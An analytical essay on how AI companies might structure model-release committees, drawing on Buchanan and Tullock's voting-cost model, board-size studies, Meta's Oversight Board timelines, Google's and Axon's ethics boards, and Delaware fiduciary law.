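Every new committee member has papers to read, questions to ask and a vote that others may need to win. In a three-hour meeting, five members can speak for 36 minutes each, but fifteen can speak for 12. If the members want different things, they will probably spend more of that time bargaining, as Hansmann found with owners. Supporters of wider committees reply that a slower decision may be better. To weigh the two claims, we need a way to compare the time a committee spends with the harm it prevents.

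### Buchanan and Tullock's model

In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts. They imagine a person choosing this rule in advance, when she doesn't know which questions will come up or which side she will be on.

External cost is the harm a person can expect when other people make decisions against her interests. It is high if any one person can act for the whole group. For example, if every resident of a town could order repairs to her own street and all the taxpayers shared the bill, the town would spend too much on streets. External cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero when everyone must agree, because each person can block anything that would hurt her.

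Decision cost is the time and effort that members spend reaching agreement. It rises as more of them have to agree, and rises steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs three votes out of nine, the others can replace a member who makes unreasonable demands. If it needs all nine, any member can hold out for most of the gains. Buchanan and Tullock also count the value of agreements that the group never reaches. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and they saw no general reason why that should be a simple majority.

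Suppose *q* members of a nine-member committee must agree before a company can release a model. Let the external cost be 100 × (1 − *q*/9) and the decision cost be 2^(*q*−3), in the same units.

| Members who must agree | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if delay costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.6 | 2 | 57.6 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 44.4 | 4 | 48.4 | 52.4 |
| 6 | 33.3 | 8 | 41.3 | 49.3 |
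| 7 | 22.2 | 16 | 38.2 | 54.2 |
| 8 | 11.1 | 32 | 43.1 | 75.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 64 | 64.0 | 128.0 |

The sum of the external and decision costs is lowest, at about 38, when seven members must agree. Each extra vote lowers the external cost by about 11 but doubles the decision cost. Going from six votes to seven raises the decision cost by 8, which is less than the 11 saved, but going from seven to eight raises it by 16, which is more. If delay costs twice as much, the best number falls to six, with a total of about 49. If the harm doubles instead, the best number rises to eight.

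These numbers are fictional. To replace them, researchers would need to know how often committees under each rule approve models that later do harm, how bad the harm is, how many days each rule adds and what each day of delay costs. They would have to compare many committees with different rules, but frontier AI companies make few such decisions, mostly in private. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe from past cases. The example can show whether a committee should require more or fewer votes when a cost changes, but not how many votes OpenAI should require.

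### Who belongs to the group

Buchanan and Tullock assumed that everyone the group might harm belongs to it, which isn't true of a committee at an AI company. If nine executives must all agree to a release, that rule protects each of them from the others, but it doesn't protect a hospital that attackers might target with the model.

Suppose half the external cost in the example falls on outsiders like the hospital. No voting rule among the executives reduces that half, so the lowest total cost is about 75, at six votes. If some of the nine members represented the outsiders perfectly, the lowest total would be 38 again, or 49 if the mixed membership doubled the cost of reaching agreement. On these numbers, representing the outsiders would be worth a good deal of extra argument, although this depends heavily on the assumption that members represent them perfectly.

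In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock separate the difficulty of deciding in a larger group from the difficulty of deciding under a stricter rule. A majority of 100 people is 51 and a majority of 1,000 is 501, so the larger group has more trouble deciding under the same rule. Adding four seats to a committee of five raises a majority from three votes to five. But getting five votes from nine people is easier than getting them from all five members of a smaller committee, because a proposer who fails to persuade one member can try the others.

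A company can therefore limit the delay by keeping majority voting when it adds members. Giving each new group a veto would slow decisions much more, since anyone with a veto could hold out for concessions, even on a small committee.

Buchanan and Tullock expected people with very different backgrounds to bargain for longer, because each knows less about what the others will accept. Such people also fear each other's decisions more, so they want rules that require wider agreement, but they already take too long to agree for such rules to be practical. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a community like this should decide fewer things collectively. A mixed committee at an AI company could likewise consider only the most consequential releases and leave minor updates to staff, provided that the committee itself decides which updates are minor.

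### Small boards and company value

Most of the evidence on committee size comes from company boards. *Higher market valuation of companies with a small board of directors* (Yermack, 1996) compared board size with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets, at 452 large US industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. Companies with smaller boards had a higher Q, even after the study controlled for company size, industry, growth opportunities and insider shareholdings.

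An earlier version of Yermack's paper, *The Superior Performance of Companies with Small Boards of Directors*, used 792 companies and found that company value fell as boards grew from four directors to ten, then levelled off. Anthropic's board has seven directors, so adding two would keep it within the range where companies with larger boards had lower values.

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, found that company value fell with board size at simple companies but rose with it at complex ones, which need more advice. They traced this to the number of outside directors. They also found some evidence that value rose with the proportion of insiders on the board at companies that do a lot of research, and they suggest that insiders' knowledge of the company matters more there.

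A frontier AI company arguably fits both descriptions. It needs advice on subjects from cyberattacks to export law, which favours more outsiders, but its own researchers know things about the model that no outsider does. It could add both outside directors and insiders, which would make the board large, or keep the board small and get the advice another way.

These studies are also weak evidence about cause and effect. A company in trouble may add directors to get help, which would make larger boards look harmful, and a successful company may add them because it has grown more complicated. The studies also don't measure delay. Market value leaves out most harm to outsiders, so a board that blocked a profitable but dangerous release might lower Tobin's Q while doing what its outside members were there to do. The results are still evidence against the rule that small boards are always better.

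### Ninety days at the Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board publishes its timetable, so its speed is easier to judge. In *Preparing the Way Forward for Facebook's Oversight Board*, Facebook (2020) expected the Board to decide a case, and the company to act on the decision, within about 90 days. The 90 days originally began when Facebook made its own decision about the content. In March 2021 the Board moved the start to the day it takes up a case, according to Reuters' *Facebook Oversight Board changes timeline rules for action on case appeals* (2021). People could therefore wait longer for a ruling, even though the limit was still 90 days.

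Facebook's 2020 plan also included a faster route for urgent cases, but the Board didn't use it for years. Under rules the Board announced in 2023, Meta refers an urgent case, the co-chairs accept or reject it, and a panel decides it on behalf of the whole Board. The panel can publish a ruling within 48 hours but may take up to 30 days, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will take on more cases and make decisions faster*. Silicon UK's *Meta Oversight Board Pledges Quicker Case Reviews* reports that the fastest rulings come without public consultation. The Board saves time by using fewer of its members and hearing from fewer people.

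The Board takes longer over broad questions. In November 2025, Meta asked for advice on extending Community Notes, its user-written labels, to other countries. The Board published its opinion between four and five months later, on 26 March 2026 (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). Meta may also take time to answer. After two rulings on deepfakes in September 2026, it had 60 days to respond to the Board's recommendations (Engadget, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*).

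### Europe's code of practice

The European Union invited many people to help write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Other counts range from nearly 1,000 in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to more than 1,400 in Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The stakeholders included model developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders.

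The EU AI Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code of practice on general-purpose AI, according to *European Commission Publishes GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), but the Commission published the final version on 10 July, 69 days late, after three drafts. The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August, so their developers had 23 days to study the final code.

The dates alone can't show that the number of participants caused the delay, because some of the companies involved also wanted more time. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses and their customers had pressed the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act. The thousand or so stakeholders also didn't have to agree, since the 13 experts wrote the code. Buchanan and Tullock's model suggests that if each stakeholder had held a veto,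 there might still be no code.

### Seven weeks at the top

AI companies overtake one another in less time than either process takes. Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. When it published its finding in July 2026, the lead on that index had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and no later model had come close to matching it.

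A standard Oversight Board case takes 90 days, nearly twice as long as the typical seven-week lead, so a company that waited that long to release the world's best model would often lose its lead before release. The code's 69-day delay was also longer than seven weeks, but an urgent ruling would fit within that time, as would the 30-day government review in the June 2026 executive order.

Seven weeks is a measure of competition at the top, not a deadline for safety decisions, since a company can lose first place and still sell its model. Its committee can start work before the model is finished. If a 90-day review begins 60 days before the model would otherwise be ready, it delays the release by 30 days, or less if other tests would have held it up anyway. The committee would have to keep up with changes to the model during those 60 days, which would be hard for part-time members.

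### Who loses when a release waits

A company that delays a release loses some revenue and perhaps its lead, while its rivals gain. Customers go without a better model for a while, unless a rival sells one as good.

For some people the delay is a benefit. If we don't count delay as a drawback in the nine-member example, only the external cost is left, and the best rule is unanimity. Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous a model is and still want different voting rules, because one of them wants a faster decision.

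The case for hurrying often rests on competition with China. Austin quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission: "We need to win this SI [superintelligence] race absolutely, and we are winning". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports a similar argument from some in the industry, who warn that new rules could slow development and put the United States at a disadvantage.

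Most Americans seem willing to accept some loss of speed. The 86% support for independent safety standards that Austin cites comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As Austin quotes the question, it included the words "even if it slows down AI development", so respondents knew about the possible delay. The pollsters interviewed 1,202 adults in late September, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points, according to 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*.

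However, the question was about standards, not about who sits on the committee. Someone could want strict standards and still be happy for a small committee of executives to apply them in an afternoon. The quoted words also don't specify how much slower development would be, and a respondent who would accept a month's delay might object to a year's.

Some respondents to the same poll who accepted a delay did not say they wanted one when asked about the pace of development. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that 30% wanted a pause so that safety could be assessed, 47% wanted slower development for the same reason, 14% favoured the current pace and 5% favoured a faster one. Since 86% supported the standards but only 77% wanted a pause or a slowdown, at least 9% supported the standards without choosing either.

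Mentioning safety may also have encouraged people to choose a slower pace. When a poll by the Associated Press and NORC asked more simply whether AI was developing too fast, a smaller majority, 64%, said it was, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Another 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

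A July poll, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), covered questions closer to the one a release committee decides. It found that 89% of US adults backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. But a company can't work out whom to appoint from public support for caution. In a Fox News survey reported in Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to rapid progress, but there was little agreement about who should regulate it.

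One company's committee can also slow AI much less than the polls might suggest. If OpenAI waits three months and its rivals don't, the world gets nearly the same AI from other companies. The delay helps mainly if OpenAI's model is unusually dangerous or the committee uses the time to make it safer. A standard that binds every company slows all of them, so people who want a slower pace have good reason to care more about common rules than about committee seats.

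A long delay can be worthwhile even for people who aren't opposed to speed. Suppose a 30-day review costs customers $10 million a day in lost benefits, or $300 million in total. The review would break even with a 1% chance of preventing $30 billion in harm. For a minor update that could do at most $1 billion in harm, the same review would need a 30% chance of preventing that harm to break even.

People who want AI development to slow down should still worry about committees that are slow to act. If a training run looks dangerous and the committee needs two weeks to agree on a halt, the run continues for those two weeks.

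### Deadlines and small panels

A deadline limits how long members can argue, but its effect depends on what happens when they miss it. Members who favour release can stall if the model is released automatically after 30 days, and opponents can stall if it is held until the committee agrees. The company can also use up the time by sending its test results late. The Oversight Board's 2021 change suggests part of the answer, which is to start the clock when the committee takes up the case. An AI committee could also wait to start it until the company has handed over all the papers.

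Small panels also save time, but they can leave out the people the company widened the committee to include. If three of nine members represent affected groups and the company draws a panel of three at random, the panel has about a 24% chance of including none of those representatives. Reserving one place for them would prevent that, though a nurses' representative might then be the only person there to speak for translators. Letting the full committee overrule the panel within a few weeks would give the missing members some protection, but only against decisions the company can reverse.

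### Halt first, review later

Acting too slowly is most dangerous when something has already gone wrong, so it makes sense to use different rules for stopping work and for releasing models. Buchanan and Tullock recommended stricter rules for decisions that could severely harm a person. A company might require seven of nine votes to release a model but let one safety officer halt a training run, subject to review by the full committee within two weeks.

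Letting all nine members order halts would be riskier than giving that power to one named safety officer. In Buchanan and Tullock's example, a town where every resident could order street repairs spent too much because whoever gave the order paid only a small part of the cost. They point out that a single road commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. A safety officer who has to explain each halt to the committee would likewise probably order fewer unnecessary ones.

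But an insider may be too reluctant to halt a run, particularly if the chief executive sets her pay. The Oversight Board has a similar weakness in urgent cases, because it relies on Meta to refer them. An AI company could reduce this problem by letting any two outside members call an emergency meeting, even if they can't stop the run themselves.

Reviewing a decision afterwards works much less well for model releases than for social media posts. The Oversight Board issues "summary" decisions about posts after Meta has reversed itself, so it can examine a mistake without delaying the correction. An AI company can restart a training run, but it can't undo an attack someone has carried out with its model, so an outsider who reviews a release afterwards can only help with the next one.

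### Rules in advance

Outsiders could also write the rules and leave insiders to apply them. Suppose a mixed committee would delay each of six releases a year by three weeks, or 18 weeks in total. If its members instead spent 18 weeks writing a standard, staff could apply it to every release without another long debate, at least until it needed revising.

The Community Notes opinion worked somewhat like this. The Board listed conditions under which Meta should leave a country out of the expansion or delay the launch there, such as an armed conflict or an approaching election, but didn't tell Meta to stop the expansion. Meta can check most of those conditions without asking the Board about each country. Europe's code also puts the discussion before the individual decisions, so even a late code doesn't make each later release wait for a thousand people to discuss it.

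Buchanan and Tullock thought people would agree more easily on general rules than on particular cases, because they can't predict which side a rule will favour later. At an AI company, many people can predict how a rule will affect them. A hospital's representative already expects to bear some of the risk of a cyberattack, and the head of sales already expects to gain from a release. They may argue about a general standard nearly as hard as they would have argued about a particular model, though they would have to argue only once for several models.

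The rules will also become outdated. If the leading model changes every seven weeks, a standard that outsiders revise once a year may have to cover seven new leading models before the next revision, and one of them may be able to do something no one anticipated. Staff will have to interpret the old rule, and they may prefer the reading that lets them release the model. The standard could require staff to send any model with an unforeseen dangerous capability to the full committee, which would slow only those releases. An outside evaluator would have to check for such capabilities, because otherwise the people who want to avoid the delay would decide whether to report them.

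## Whether representatives can speak for others and keep their independence

The nine-member example supported mixed committees partly because of the assumption that the new members would represent outsiders perfectly, which real representatives won't do. A company may pick people whom the outsiders would never have chosen, and company law may stop those people from passing on what they learn. Even a well-chosen, loyal representative achieves little if the company can ignore her.

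### Google's council of eight

Google tried choosing society's representatives itself in 2019. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, announced an advisory council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council would meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Five of the eight members were academics. The others were William Burns, a former diplomat; Dyan Gibbens, whose company built autonomous systems for the defence industry; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

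Google's staff led the protests. They objected most to James, citing her views on transgender people and immigration. Gibbens was also contentious, because thousands of employees had earlier protested against Google supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone imaging. On 30 March Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, said he wouldn't take up his seat. By 1 April, 855 employees and 143 outsiders had signed a letter against the council's make-up, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Nearly 2,500 employees eventually wanted James removed. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

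Google had said that members "do not speak for their institutions". But according to the protest letter quoted by Boing Boing (2019), the person who took credit for choosing James defended the choice as "diversity of thought". James (2019) similarly wrote in *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* that she had joined to offer a conservative leader's perspective and test it against people who might disagree. So she was there partly because of an outlook that millions of Americans share, though none of them had chosen her.

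The letter asked Google to put "representatives from vulnerable communities at the center of decision-making". Its signers had no more authority than Google to decide which communities those were. James had her own grievance to raise about reports that Google's search results were skewed against conservatives. Google hadn't published any criteria for membership, so neither side could appeal to a rule, and they argued about James instead.

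In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University said the discussion might have gone differently if Google had explained its criteria and what it hoped the council would achieve. Ellen Pao, an investor and diversity campaigner, criticized Google in the same article for not telling the members whom they would be working with. Better preparation might have kept Acquisti, but it probably would not have satisfied employees who thought James had no place on any such council.

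### Four ways to choose a member

A company can choose the members itself, let outside groups nominate them, hold an election or draw lots.

| Method | Who can replace the member | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by the company | The company | It can avoid critics, or drop members under pressure |
| Nomination by outside groups | The group that nominated her | Somebody still decides which groups may nominate |
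| Election | The voters | A small, organised group can win if few people vote |
| Lot | Nobody, until her term ends | She has no group to consult or answer to |

Members appointed by a company don't always obey it. The police equipment maker Axon chose its own ethics board, and members later resigned in protest. Three of the first eight members came from law enforcement or a policing organisation, according to Axon's launch announcement. Barry Friedman and Miles Brundage, two of the other five, were among those who resigned. Meta's Oversight Board is more independent because a committee of its own members chooses their successors.

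Members from campaigning groups don't necessarily represent those groups. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the digital rights group EFF, sat on Axon's board "in her personal capacity" (EFF, 2022). EFF couldn't tell her how to vote, and Axon couldn't claim EFF's approval for its products.

If a group nominated its own committee member, it could replace one who ignored it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that companies and governments shouldn't give out formal roles purely by invitation, and suggest objective criteria for access. For example, any hospital association above a certain size could help choose one member. A criterion like this would have given Google's critics a rule to argue about, though a size requirement would favour established organisations over a small patients' group that knew more.

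Elections work best when there is a clear list of voters. A company knows who its employees are, but it has no list of the people a future cyberattack might harm. It could let customers vote, but Meta's experiment with user votes failed for lack of turnout. If 10 million people can vote and only 2% do, a group that can mobilise 100,001 voters, about 1% of the electorate, wins a two-way contest. Cohen and Suzor cite research on digital democracy in Madrid and Taiwan, where well-connected citizens exploited the rules in this way.

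A lottery prevents both the company and organised groups from choosing a favourite, but it can't fill a seat meant for translators or hospitals. No method suits every seat, so employees could elect their member and hospitals could nominate theirs, while the company or an independent committee appoints the security expert.

### What a director owes the group that chose her

A representative who joins a company's board owes the company a fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company as a whole. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are incorporated, this duty is the same no matter who chose her.

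In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director who serves two companies owes full loyalty to both. Two directors of UOP, an oil technology company, also worked for its majority owner, Signal. They used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study found that buying the rest of UOP would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. Signal paid $21, and UOP's outside directors never saw the study.

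A union's nominee on an AI company's board is in a similar position. She can tell the other directors what employees fear, and vote against a plan if she thinks it would damage the company by driving employees away. But she can't follow the union's instructions to vote for something she believes is bad for the company, or give the union the board's confidential papers to help it bargain.

Delaware courts have been more lenient with investors, who can generally see the same information as the director they put on the board when everyone understands that she represents them. A union or charity without shares can't rely on that exception and would need the board's agreement in advance.

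Confidentiality makes it harder for the group to judge its representative. Suppose she votes against a release, loses six to one and has to keep the vote secret. The group sees only that the company released the model. It might replace her for failing to oppose the release, or keep a successor who never opposes one.

A director of a public benefit corporation has more freedom over how to vote, because she must weigh more than shareholders' returns. She can vote to delay a profitable model because it endangers hospitals, without having to argue that the delay will eventually raise profits. The other directors can also vote to release it if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and reach a balance that someone of sound judgement could accept.

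The hospitals can't sue to enforce that balance. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them. Only shareholders can bring such lawsuits, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth, whichever is less. A campaign group with $2 million of Anthropic shares could bring a case that a hospital couldn't. These rules also don't relax the duty of confidentiality.

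### A dangerous capability learned in confidence

Suppose a hospital association nominated one of the directors on an AI company's board. A confidential test shows that an unreleased model can break into software that many hospitals use, and most of the board wants to release the model anyway.

She can raise the danger with the other directors and the company's lawyers, ask to see the test records and insist that the minutes include her objection. Delaware law gives directors a right to inspect company records for purposes related to their job. She could also propose that the company warn the software's maker in confidence or submit the model to the government's voluntary review, and the board can authorise either step.

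If the board refuses, telling the hospital association would probably breach her duty, even though the association is the reason she has a seat. Telling the press would be riskier still, and publishing how the attack works could help criminals before hospitals had time to repair their software.

Her position is less clear if she goes to the government. A federal trade secrets law protects people who report a suspected violation of law in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The Securities and Exchange Commission also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. Both would help her if the company had lied to investors about the test, but having a dangerous model may not break any law.

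California's 2025 frontier AI law protects employees responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. The protection applies even when the company has broken no law, but the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An outside director who votes on a test isn't an employee, so they may have less protection than the engineer who ran it.

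As an adviser, the same woman would normally owe the company no fiduciary duty. Her confidentiality agreement would determine what she could disclose, and she could refuse to sign it unless it let her report serious dangers to a named agency. But she would have no legal right to inspect the company's records, and the company could usually end her contract. If she were a director of a Delaware company, her fellow directors couldn't dismiss her, because that power belongs mainly to shareholders.

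A better arrangement would keep her on the board and extend the protections in California's law to outside directors. Legislators could also name an agency with the expertise to judge a report and the security to keep it secret. She still couldn't tell the association everything, but she could report to an agency with the power to act.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon's advisers had more freedom to speak than a director would, and little formal power. They spent more than a year considering the company's idea for a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would use the drone only when it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. The vote implies twelve members, one more than Schuett and colleagues counted.

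On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to station the drones in schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

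Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. They also listed some successes, such as Axon keeping facial recognition out of its products and withdrawing a tool for collecting data from social media.

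Axon paused the drone project the same day. Smith said the announcement was meant to start a conversation and regretted that members had left before hearing the company's answers to their technical questions (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*).

Three months later Axon introduced a new advisory council. Axon called the council independent, although one of the company's executive vice presidents led it. The council would advise on "a limited number of products per year". By September 2023, The Markup could find no public reports from the council, and Axon was still exploring armed drones, though it had none for sale. Axon had also bought a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots for the military and police.

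Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that could recognise about 7,000 people on watch lists, Sentinel Colorado reported. Smith said the technology had become much more accurate since 2019, when the ethics board led the company to give it up. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations. The board had delayed the technology by about six years, but it no longer existed and so could not ask for those evaluations before the trial began.

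### What participants get to decide

Participation also fails less visibly when people take part willingly but are never involved in an important decision. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the authors. They first compared nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to social choice theory, and drew out four questions to ask of any project, which cover why participation is wanted, what is open to discussion, who takes part and in what form. They then placed the projects on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the project.

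Most projects consulted people about particular details of a system and left the key design decisions to researchers. Several of the older traditions call it "pseudo-participation" when people can choose only among options that somebody else has written. A release committee could do this by asking its public member to comment on a model's warning labels while the executives decide whether to release it.

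The researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used proxies, either people who stood in for the affected group or algorithms that simulated its views. Proxies make the problem of representation worse, because the group may not know that someone has spoken for it.

An article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, apparently refers to this review but slightly overstates its findings. It says the "vast majority" of 80 "initiatives" consulted people on narrow details. Delgado and colleagues wrote "most", and they sampled published research, which can't show how often AI companies do the same.

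*Going Public* (2023), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, came closer to that question. Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts about participation in commercial AI labs. They found that it was expensive and scattered across teams, and gave participants no decision-making power. Cohen and Suzor quote the study's description of the usual format as "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations". The study predates Anthropic's publication of its experiment with public input, so it describes the industry at an earlier stage. According to the OECD article, every major AI lab now runs some kind of public consultation, but more consultation doesn't mean that participants have more power.

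The newer *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it. This looks more encouraging than what Delgado and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that practice has improved, because the selection criteria differed. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, while Delgado and colleagues included papers that merely called themselves participatory.

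Some small projects aim to share control. The OECD article reports that New York University researchers and local partners are building a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi. Community councils are meant to oversee its data, updates and deployment. The project is at an early stage, and travel, translation and payments to participants already cost more than a typical AI development budget allows for. A frontier company could easily afford those costs.

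### Resignation and published dissent

Defenders of advisory seats reply that a member without a veto can still resign in public or publish her disagreement, and that the prospect of either makes a company listen to her. Cohen and Suzor argue more generally that orderly consultations can hide disagreement and leave out awkward topics, so they want outsiders to have ways to challenge a company's decisions. They also note that companies listen more to groups that bring in revenue, which suggests that a company would take a hospital association's protest more seriously if the association's members were large customers.

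The Axon case is the best support for this reply. The company had disregarded an 8–4 vote, but it stopped the project on the day nine board members resigned. EFF's supporters and others had also criticized the plan, but the timing makes it likely that the resignations mattered. However, the risk of losing its board hadn't deterred Axon from announcing the project, and once the members had left, they could only criticize later decisions from outside.

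Acquisti's refusal to serve on Google's council had no visible effect of its own. The staff petition, which involved far more people, ended the council but didn't give anyone else a say in Google's AI. Employees had more influence than the people appointed to advise the company, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

Resignation would probably work less well against a model release. Friedman pointed out that Axon couldn't have produced the drone for a couple of years, so nobody was at risk during the four days between the announcement and the pause. If an AI company released a dangerous model on Thursday and withdrew it on Monday, attackers would have four days to use it.

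Axon had also announced its plan, so the board was free to explain what was wrong with it. A director who resigns over a secret test result can say much less. Securities rules help a little at a listed company such as Anthropic. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, and its executives know this, the company must describe the disagreement in a public filing within four business days. It must also file any letter the director has sent it about the circumstances. A private company has no such duty, and even at a listed one the filing could come after the release.

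Publishing dissent lets a member object and keep her seat. An AI company could agree to publish the vote on each major release a week beforehand, with the minority's reasons but without details that would help an attacker. The hospital association could then see how its nominee had voted and protest while the decision could still change. Someone other than the company, perhaps an embedded evaluator, would need to check what was left out, because executives could otherwise withhold any embarrassing objection by calling it a security risk.
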